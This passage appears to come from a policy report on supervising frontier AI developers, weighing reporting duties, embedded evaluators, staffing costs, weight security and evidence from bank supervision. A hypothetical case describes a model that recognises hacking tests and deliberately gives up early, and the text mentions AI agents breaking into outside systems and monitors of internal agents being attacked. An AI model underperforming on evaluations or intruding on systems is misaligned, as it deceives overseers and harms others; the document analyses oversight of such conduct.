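Officials also have to find out who meets the test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or deploy a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register, so its officials must work out whom the law covers. A government could also encourage companies to come forward by letting only those that take part in regulation buy the newest AI chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.

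### Regular reports and further requests

Wills would have developers report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation would add a confidential quarterly report on how far AI has taken over the developer's own research. The report would include figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the results that a person reviews. A developer would have four business days to report any large change between quarters. It could face penalties for knowingly reporting false figures, but never for a truthful report alone.

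*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes two more numbers for each new generation of models, the time the developer took to build it and the time an independent team took to check it. If checking falls steadily further behind, the developer is building on models that nobody has properly reviewed. The paper cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

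Standard reports work poorly when the law doesn't clearly define what developers must report. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. A 2022 US law on reporting cyber attacks has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later, the incidents the law covers still had no settled definition. A supervisor who can ask about anything unusual depends much less on such definitions.

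Bennett's test for what supervisors should see is whether the developer's own safety staff rely on it, or ought to. The more a safety case depends on a piece of evidence, the stronger the reason to look at it. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) In practice, supervisors would mainly want:

- **Safety evaluations**, including tests that the developer abandoned. They would also want to test versions of the model without its usual training to refuse requests, which show what it could do if the safeguards failed.
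- **Risk assessments**, with earlier drafts and any objections from staff.
- **Records of model behaviour**, such as logs of what agents did and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The developer would remove customers' identities first.
- **Internal deployment**, meaning which unreleased models staff use, what those models have permission to do, and who reads the alerts when one misbehaves.

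Supervisors could usually leave training algorithms alone, since these are among a developer's most valuable secrets and Bennett doubts that supervisors would need them. They would still check how well the company guards the algorithms, which they can do without reading them. They would need training data only in special cases, for example if someone might have tampered with it. They would leave pricing and the choice of research topics to the company. Wills also wants their mandate limited to the most serious risks, with other matters left to other regulators.

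Developers have begun to grant some of this access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not question the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data.

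Anthropic has since gone further by giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

These trials show that outside evaluators can learn useful things in a few weeks, but, like auditors, they can't order a developer to change anything.

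### Examining the company before the model

A supervisory team can't repeat every test a much larger developer has run. Bank supervisors have the same problem, so they mostly judge how well a bank manages its own risks and leave the bank responsible for them. Bennett proposes the same approach for AI. Supervisors would begin with the developer's risk management and look deeper when it seems weak, for instance by trying to repeat a surprising safety test.

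In an examination of this kind, the supervisor mostly asks simple questions, such as who chose the tests, whether that person could delay a launch, and what happened the last time a model did badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they consider more revealing than the number of projects stopped. A developer whose staff have raised 30 objections in a year without changing one decision probably has a problem, however well its models score on tests.

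Retesting one model tells supervisors only about that model, but weak controls can affect every model a company builds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI systems, argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

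But the approach is less reliable for AI than for banks. Banks and their supervisors have widely accepted measures of risk, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how safe a model is. A developer can follow its procedures faithfully and still misjudge a model's safety, because the procedures are untested. An AI supervisor should therefore be quicker to test models directly, and should test a few at random even at companies that seem well run.

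Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do far more testing. In *The Frontier Scenario*, its fictional account of a year at a supervised developer, government specialists test each new frontier model before the company uses it internally and again before release. The company gives 45 days' notice of internal use, and the specialists have 30 days to test the model. If they find nothing in that time, the company can go ahead.

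That is close to licensing with a deadline. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets a model be released when the testers are too busy. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same criticism of another plan for tests before release, saying the plan's force would depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish in time. If supervisors judge the company's controls first, they can save their testers for the models that most need them. In the fictional account, the examiners also know the company well enough to notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, which would be a good reason to test the model.

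### A surprising test result

Suppose a developer called Alder has trained a model that it won't release for months. On 1 March it tells its supervisors that it plans to run 2,000 copies as research agents from 1 April. Under Alder's safety policy, the model must first attempt 50 hacking tasks, and Alder has to tighten its controls if the model solves 40 or more. The new model solves 12, although the previous one solved 31 and was worse at almost everything else.

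A fixed threshold would let this model through. A supervisor who knows Alder's models would want to know why the score fell, and the response could then move up the enforcement ladder:

1. **2 March: a question.** The supervisor asks the head of testing about the score. The testers suspect a software fault, but they haven't investigated because 12 is so far below 40.
2. **4 March: a request for records.** Supervisors ask for the logs of all 50 attempts. In 23 of them, the model wrote that the task looked like a test and then gave up early.
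3. **9 March: a private finding.** A letter gives Alder seven days to explain the result and propose a better test. Alder can go on studying the model in a sealed environment.
4. **16 March: a joint test.** Alder's staff and the supervisors' specialists spend a week making the tasks look like ordinary work. The model now solves 44, so Alder's own policy requires tighter controls.
5. **27 March: a delay.** Alder says that its existing monitoring is good enough and that a rival is ahead. The supervisors disagree, and order it in writing to wait until 17 April.
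6. **17 April: a limited start.** Alder has cut off the agents' internet access and shown in a drill that it can stop them all within ten minutes. It starts with 200 agents, and supervisors read the monitoring reports every week before it adds more.

Alder loses 16 days. If the logs had shown a software fault, Alder could have repaired the test, run it again and started the agents on time. If Alder had secretly started the agents anyway, the supervisors could have fined it and, in an extreme case, acted against its licence.

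Letters would be too slow for some dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting certain senior officials halt a project immediately in response to an imminent and severe threat. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

In the same month, a developer called Birch finishes a cheaper version of a model that has been on sale for a year. Birch's regular report shows that the new version scores slightly lower than the original and has no new tools. A supervisor phones to confirm that it can't do anything the original couldn't. Birch launches it on the planned day, without having to apply for permission.

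Birch hears from the supervisors again in May, when they open a horizontal examination of whether models hold back on tests. Birch does two extra days of testing and gets the improved tasks in return, though the supervisors don't say which company's model prompted the improvements. Wills expects sharing good practice in this way to be one of the first useful things a supervisor does.

The case is favorable to the supervisors because one of them noticed that a reassuring score was suspiciously low, and the model had written down why it gave up. If the model hadn't recorded its reason, or if the supervisor had only checked that the score was below 40, Alder would have started all 2,000 agents on 1 April. A written rule requiring developers to explain any large drop in a score would catch this case without a supervisor, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

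### Staff, fees and hiring

Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, and says the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the largest banks in 2014. At the same ratio, supervising the AI developers would take 45 to 120 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including office space and equipment, the total would be $18 million to $48 million a year.

For comparison, Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which is too small to assess models systematically. The $48 million is small by the industry's standards. If six developers shared it equally, each would pay $8 million, or 0.8 percent of the $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger.

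The real number of staff could be much higher. Bank supervisors work with standard accounts and established methods, while AI supervisors would have to develop many of their own tests. *The Frontier Scenario* gives its developer 10 to 12 resident examiners and makes it the twelfth company in the scheme. Teams of that size at all 12 companies would need 120 to 144 examiners, plus the specialists who test models. The trigger would affect staffing even more. If it covered 30 companies, full teams at the banking ratio would need 450 to 600 people. A supervisor could then keep full teams for the leading developers and have a shared team watch the rest.

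AI tools might do some of the reading, but supervisors can't yet count on them to greatly reduce the number of staff needed. The Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that METR and Redwood Research gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

Financial regulators usually charge the companies they oversee. A company could use its payments as leverage, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would have all participating developers pay into a common fund that an independent body manages. The law could base each company's share on its spending on AI. The fee would then stay the same whether supervisors found 20 problems or none, and a company couldn't cut its bill by cooperating less.

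Hiring will probably be harder than raising the money. Wills accepts that governments often won't match the industry's salaries, and suggests that they attract people by offering public service and real authority over important decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation would use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. But not every supervisor has to be a leading AI researcher. In the Alder case, someone only had to remember the previous score and be stubborn enough to ask about it. Security engineers and experienced bank examiners could do much of this work, and a smaller group of specialists could handle the tests.

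### Keeping model weights secure

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If a supervisor kept the weights of six developers' best models in its own offices, a thief could steal them all in one break-in. Bennett therefore proposes that supervisors examine weights only at the developer's offices. They could read most ordinary documents remotely, as bank supervisors do.

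Charnock and colleagues agree that working on site allows tighter physical security, but warn that visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their work. They suggest vetting the visitors, keeping them away from other operations and limiting what they can take out of the building. Contracts could also stop visitors from joining a competitor for a period afterwards.

Anthropic already does part of this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. A government supervisor should not rely entirely on the developer's computers, because the developer could see which files the supervisor's staff opened and prepare its answers. The developer could also learn the government's tests and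 train its next model to pass them.

In *The Frontier Scenario*, the developer provides the model and the computing power, but government testers use their own tools in an isolated environment that the government controls. If that environment is inside the developer's building, the weights can stay there without the developer seeing the tests.

The supervisors' findings would also need protection. A list of unrepaired weaknesses at six frontier developers would be very useful to an attacker, even if it included no model weights. Supervisors could leave the detailed evidence at each company, in a sealed store where the company's staff can't alter it, and take only their conclusions back to the agency. They would then have to travel to compare evidence from several developers, which would slow horizontal examinations.

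## The case that supervision restrains risk and spares harmless work

Officials who can follow up a suspicious test score, as in the Alder case, are worth their cost only if they usually decide better than a written rule would. The argument for thinking so, which draws mainly on Wills, has four premises:

1. Nobody can specify well in advance which frontier AI work will be dangerous.
2. Officials with access to a company can tell risky work from harmless work better than a fixed rule can.
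3. They will respond in proportion to the risk they find.
4. The gain is worth the cost and the danger of giving officials discretion.

If all four are true, supervision stops more dangerous projects than fixed rules do and hinders fewer harmless ones. This can be so even if supervisors make many mistakes, as long as rules would lead to worse ones.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, developers plan 100 projects, of which 5 are dangerous. A fixed rule stops 60 percent of the dangerous projects and 30 percent of the harmless ones. An informed supervisor stops 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A captured supervisor, who has come to serve the developers' interests, stops 40 percent of the dangerous projects and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The table gives averages, so some of its figures are fractions.

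| | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Harmless projects stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Informed supervisor | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Captured supervisor | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The informed supervisor lets through fewer dangerous projects than the fixed rule and stops fewer harmless ones. But the captured supervisor makes the fewest errors in total, because most projects are harmless and it stops almost nothing. The total is therefore a poor guide unless both kinds of error are equally bad. If letting a dangerous project through does more than 3.8 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, the informed supervisor is better than the captured one. Above 26.6 times, even the fixed rule is better than the captured supervisor. The ratio is surely much higher than 26.6 for a project that could cause a catastrophe.

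A government can't know beforehand whether its supervisor will be captured. If capture is as likely as not, supervision lets through 2 dangerous projects on average, the same as the fixed rule, and stops 5.7 harmless ones instead of 28.5. If capture is more likely than that, supervision lets through more dangerous projects than the rule does, and becomes the worse choice once those projects are harmful enough.

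Discretion without better information produces none of the gain. An official who may depart from the fixed rule, but knows only whether each project breaks it, can stop more dangerous projects only by stopping more harmless ones too. To stop 4 of the 5 dangerous projects, as the informed supervisor does, the official would have to stop everything the rule forbids and a random half of everything it allows. That would stop about 62 harmless projects in total. If the official instead let a random third of the forbidden projects go ahead, only 19 harmless projects would be stopped, but 3 dangerous ones would get through.

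### Specifying danger in advance

Lawmakers can specify some dangers well. For example, a legislature could forbid a company from publishing the parameters of a model that has failed a weapons test, without hiring any supervisors. For dangers that change, it could let an agency update the legal definitions, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

But an agency has to find out what has changed before it can update anything, and much of that information is inside the companies. Even a company may be unable to apply its own definition. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the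 increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concluded in early November that the company had already crossed the twofold threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

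Applying the threshold took judgement, even though it includes a number and Anthropic had all the data. The first premise is therefore persuasive for risks like this one, but it doesn't support supervision where a danger is easy to define, since a rule would be cheaper. And if Anthropic struggled to tell where it stood, supervisors might struggle too.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's work at AI companies is the closest thing to a test of whether access helps. METR cannot order a developer to do anything, so its reviews are evidence about the value of information but not of discretion.

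METR began in February and March 2026 with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated AI research posed little risk and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too few participants and overly coarse questions.

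The October review covered a different danger, that Anthropic's models might pursue aims of their own in settings where this could do great harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

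METR investigated much more thoroughly for its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

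Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent gains can be explained as a single jump, with no lasting change in pace, only if unreleased models are left out. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration on one measure from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

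Arranging for METR to have access to Anthropic's records helped uncover an incident before METR had read them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and had found three. In August, while staff were collecting records to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A law that required companies to report known incidents would have covered only the first three.

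### What voluntary access left out

Anthropic could refuse any request, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Midway through the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A supervisor would probably want this information before almost anything else, since it shows how a developer's use of computing power compares with its promises.

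Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. In the November assessment, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further gains. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. It had made no such cuts to the October review, although it could have vetoed the entire review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November cuts made METR's work harder to check. Bot Mutiny adds that, by METR's account, METR could lose future access to companies if it criticised such cuts.

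Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company could not take away. The lack of authority is a good reason to prefer public officials with legal powers, but those officials could just as easily be understaffed or too close to the company they supervise.

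A more basic objection to the second premise is that nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of model behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra finds most of the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Even with good access, the uncertainty can be wide. METR's November benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable assumptions, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

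The problem could get worse. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how people could lose some of their current ability to check what models do. If that happens, a supervisor may understand less of its files even as it receives more of them.

Supporters of supervision can reply that whoever writes a fixed rule has the same poor methods and fewer facts. An official who knows that the acceleration is between 1.1 and 2.9 is still better informed than a member of the public who has read only that it is less than 2. This is a fair reply, but METR's reviews support only part of its premise. They show that outsiders with access learn important things about a company, but none tested how often evaluators correctly sort a company's projects into dangerous and harmless ones. The table gives the informed supervisor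 an advantage of 80 percent against 60, but nobody has measured such a figure for AI.

Cotra also objects to judgements that rest on secret evidence. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outside scientists can't tell careful evaluators from friendly ones, and rival companies can't copy safety methods that work. A supervisor might be more open than METR, because legislators, rather than the company, could decide what stays secret. But bank supervisors keep even their examination reports private, so a legislature that wanted more openness would have to require it.

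### Responding in proportion

Even well-informed officials may make bad decisions. An official who lets a disaster happen can expect a public inquiry, but few people will ever hear about a harmless project that was delayed for three months, so officials have an incentive to block too much. Daily contact with a company, and perhaps the hope of a job there, can also make them too lenient, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

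The export order of June 2026 is an uncomfortable example because it took two Anthropic models offline over a weakness of disputed importance. A defender of supervision would answer that the officials had discretion without much information, since they had little ongoing access to the company, and that they used a blunt legal tool. Supervisors also have milder measures, and New York's bank supervisors relied on them almost entirely, which might reflect either timidity or a sense of proportion.

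Milder measures matter because dangerous projects are rare. Even the informed supervisor in the illustration is wrong about most of the projects it stops, since 9.5 of the 13.5 are harmless. Developers can tolerate these mistakes if "stopping" a project usually means a week of extra tests, but cancelling the harmless projects would be a serious loss. Whether supervision spares harmless work therefore depends as much on how officials respond as on how well they can spot danger.

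### Candour and caution

Wills argues that supervision rewards openness, because companies that volunteer information and address concerns can expect lighter oversight. Whether a company benefits from being honest depends on how likely it is to be caught hiding something. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a model, and reporting it would mean a three-week delay. If supervisors have a 20 percent chance of discovering the fault on their own, the penalty for hiding it must be equivalent to more than 15 weeks of delay to make reporting the better choice, because a fifth of 15 weeks is three weeks. If they have a 50 percent chance, a penalty equivalent to just over six weeks is enough. Openness therefore depends on supervisors being able to find problems themselves and treating companies that report them more leniently.

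Anthropic wrote two versions of its August report and was franker about the speed of its research in the one that outsiders could not read, which is some evidence that confidentiality helps. But METR had no power to delay a model, and a developer may write more guardedly for officials who have that power.

Supervision may also reassure companies that would like to be more careful. A developer with doubts about a risky project may go ahead anyway because it expects its rivals to do the same. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, as the key step in verifying promises to slow down. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors inside some banks. If the same officials watched every leading developer, each company would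 have better grounds for believing that the others had kept their promises.

To assure a company that its rivals were complying, supervisors would have to announce whether each company had complied, even if they kept the details private. They could not offer this assurance about a rival in a country without supervision. A cautious company might also doubt that officials were as strict with its competitors as with itself, and confidentiality would make that hard to check.

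### Costs and uncertainty

The staff of an AI supervisor might cost up to $48 million a year, on the banking ratio. Suppose that developers spend three times as much on answering the supervisor's questions, and that it raises ten false alarms a year, each delaying a harmless project at a cost of $100 million. The total would be about $1.2 billion a year. Supervision would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, or about 1 in 840.

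Nobody can say whether supervision would achieve that. In this calculation, more than 80 percent of the cost comes from delays, so a supervisor that hired twice as many people and halved its false alarms as a result would cost less overall.

METR's November study suggests that answering questions need not burden developers much. The study took about 28 person-weeks of the evaluators' time, but the fifteen or so interviews can't have taken much of the Anthropic researchers' time. However, the company had volunteered and could refuse inconvenient requests. Under a legal duty, developers might have a lawyer read every answer first, which would cost more and make the answers less useful.

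Supervision also creates uncertainty for developers, a drawback Wills acknowledges. A developer can plan around a fixed rule before starting a project, but a supervisor may object after the developer has spent the money. In the illustration, the informed supervisor stops a third as many harmless projects as the rule does. This advantage disappears if an unexpected stop does more than three times as much damage as a foreseeable one. Supervisors can reduce the uncertainty by raising concerns early, which is easier if they are in regular contact with developers. They can also publish guidance, but companies may soon treat it as a rule.

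The danger of discretion is harder to put into dollars. An official could delay a model to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. Wills lists arbitrary decisions among the drawbacks of supervision, along with excessive deference, excessive zeal, a growing mandate and the risk of cyber attack. He concludes that none is strong enough to undermine the approach, which is a judgement about how likely they are. In the illustration, supervision is the safer choice only if the chance of capture is below one half, and a reader who expects capture to be the normal outcome should reject the fourth premise.

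### Learning before restricting

Supervision also lets a government gain expertise and early warnings while it holds off on strict rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock develop this idea into a general policy of avoiding overregulation of AI in the short term while preparing to regulate it competently if necessary. They reject leaving safety to the market, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on it. They also reject strict precautionary rules, because a government that is unsure about the risks doesn't know which activities to restrict.

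Their argument has five assumptions:

- AI that transforms society may well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible policies.
- How and when it will arrive, and how best to govern it, are very uncertain.
- It will eventually need some regulation, since it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Governments take a long time to build the ability to regulate well, so those that wait for certainty may start too late.

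The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which the recent pace of AI development makes more convincing. METR's estimate implies that in the past year Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate. If that pace continued, an agency that needed two years to hire and train its staff would start work after four years of progress at the old rate.

The essay recommends reporting duties and whistleblower protections, which Bullock has also proposed elsewhere. It also recommends legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, secure ways for allied governments to share information, better protection of model weights, and the capacity to test models before release. Winter and Bullock maintain that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is believable for hiring experts or sharing information, but less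 so for the compulsory government tests they also recommend, which could delay a release.

Winter and Bullock write that, given what is at stake, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth the cost. Someone who thinks a ban would improve the odds could use the same reasoning to defend one. Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion by assuming that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, which supporters of a ban reject.

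Preparation might also come too late, because a government that set out to learn first could still be learning when it needed to act. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Winter and Bullock want regulators to have flexible powers as well as information, and on a timescale this short the powers may matter more. A supervisor empowered from its first day to halt a project would offer some protection against finding out too late, even if it hardly ever used that power, but it could also misuse the power from the start.

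### Wills's necessity test

Wills sets a higher bar than showing that supervision is better on balance. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that a government should supervise an industry only if three conditions hold:

- No other approach to regulation can achieve the government's objective.
- The objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
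- Supervision could achieve the objective.

Under this test, the government should use a rule if the rule does well enough, even if supervision would do slightly better.

A ban might be enough if the government only wants to prevent superintelligence, and liability may be enough if it only wants companies to pay for ordinary accidents. Wills's objective is to limit the risks of AI while keeping the benefits of innovation, and each of the alternatives has trouble doing both. Bans and detailed rules tend to restrict the wrong projects, approval schemes delay harmless models when the regulator is short of staff, and liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company owns.

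A combination of other rules is a stronger alternative to supervision than any one of them alone. A law could require approval for the few irreversible steps, leave small harms to the courts and make developers report on everything else. But the reports would be of little use unless officials could ask follow-up questions and act on the answers, and those officials would in effect be supervisors. So supervision probably passes this part of the test, though as an addition to the other rules rather than a replacement for them.

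Whether supervision's objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Preventing a catastrophe could justify giving them considerable power over a handful of companies, but preventing the loss of customer files could not. This is a good reason to keep a supervisor's mandate narrow, as Wills recommends.

The requirement that supervision "could" succeed is weak, because even a supervisor that has failed for ten years could in principle have succeeded. Before a legislature gives a supervisor the power to delay a company's work, it should want to know how likely the supervisor is to succeed. METR's reviews can't show this, because METR had no such power. The best available evidence comes from industries that governments have supervised for decades.

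## Evidence from banks, nuclear plants and factories

Officials spend most of their time on the companies that worry them, so a simple comparison would probably show that heavily supervised companies are the riskiest, even if supervision makes them safer. To find out whether it does, and how much useful activity it prevents, researchers look for cases in which companies got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own riskiness. Most of these cases come from American banking, where companies report their finances in a standard format and fail often enough to study.

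### When the supervisors resigned

The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states. These associations took deposits and mostly lent the money to home buyers. In September 1983 the bank moved to Dallas with a few months' notice and offered its staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 associations between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three associations.

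Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas had lost influence in Congress, so the timing had nothing to do with the health of the associations. The study compares the district's roughly 170 federally chartered associations with those in the rest of the country from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. All of them followed the same federal rules, so the comparison measures the effect of supervision rather than of regulation in general.

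After the supervisors left, associations in the district moved into commercial property and construction loans, which were much riskier than home loans and which Congress had recently made easier for them. The share of their assets in such investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere on average, and the gap had reached about 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent more than associations elsewhere. Their capital looked slightly stronger, but only because of accounting tricks. Without those, it fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other districts, when the average association had capital of only about 3.5 percent of assets.

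In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week review. The gap in risky lending stopped widening when they arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local associations beforehand.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive because it applies failure patterns from other districts to this one. The district was also slow to close associations that were already in trouble. Associations that failed there were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been short of the required capital a year earlier.

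The falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended, does not seem to explain the pattern. The same pattern appears when Kandrac and Schlusche compare only Arkansas and Missouri, neighbouring states with little oil, and leaving Texas out hardly changes the main result. The most convincing evidence is that risky lending did not increase at ordinary commercial banks in the same district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors.

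The case also suggests that checking compliance was a poor substitute for judgement. In the savings and loan system, examiners checked financial statements against the rules but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards to fix problems. In the move, the district lost nearly all its supervisors but far fewer of its examiners. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of examinations also fell by 28 percent and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day.

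The episode shows that having almost no supervisors was dangerous when associations had new ways to gamble and little of their own money to lose. A government can't use it to judge whether a team of 20 is better than a team of 10.

### The largest banks in each district

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) addresses that question more directly. The Federal Reserve supervises bank groups through 12 regional banks, whose districts have kept the same boundaries since 1913 even though the banking industry has changed. In 2014 the largest group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A group with $20 billion would therefore have been among the most important in St Louis but a minor one in New York.

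Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top five or so banking groups in each district received at least twice as many hours of supervision as expected for their size, complexity and supervisory rating. Hirtle and colleagues then paired each top group with two similar groups that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

The banking groups that got more attention from supervisors had fewer bad loans, roughly 1.4 percent of lending compared with 1.9 percent for the others. Their profits were about as high but varied much less from year to year, and the difference was greatest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility. A fall of that size lowers the risk of default about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points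 of capital.

The method leaves out the largest banks, because no bank the size of JP Morgan Chase ranks low in any district. The largest group in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets, so the results don't directly cover the kind of company that most resembles a frontier developer. Failures were also too rare to compare, so the study relies on signs of risk such as bad loans, and the gap in bad loans is only weakly statistically significant. The biggest bank in a region may also have advantages that would make it safer under any supervisor, such as loyal depositors. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but cannot rule it out.

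Other studies also support the finding on risk. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, reviews studies that used other sources of variation in supervision, such as a bank's distance from its supervisor's office, and reports that more intensively supervised banks have less volatile income.

The evidence on whether supervision slows growth or lowers profits is less settled. Hirtle and colleagues found no loss of growth or profitability, but they note that most earlier research linked tougher examiners to slower loan growth or stricter lending standards. Their own results also changed somewhat between versions. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), summarising an earlier version, wrote that shareholders of the more closely supervised banks earned lower returns, in line with the lower risk. The savings and loan associations grew faster as soon as their supervisors had gone, so supervision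 evidently can hold growth back, though much of the growth it would have prevented in that case ended in failure.

### Two examiners, one bank

If supervision works through judgement, its results should depend on who is judging. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured how much they do. Under US law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both use the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5. Because the calendar sets the turns, banks should not be in systematically worse condition when one supervisor examines them than when the other does.

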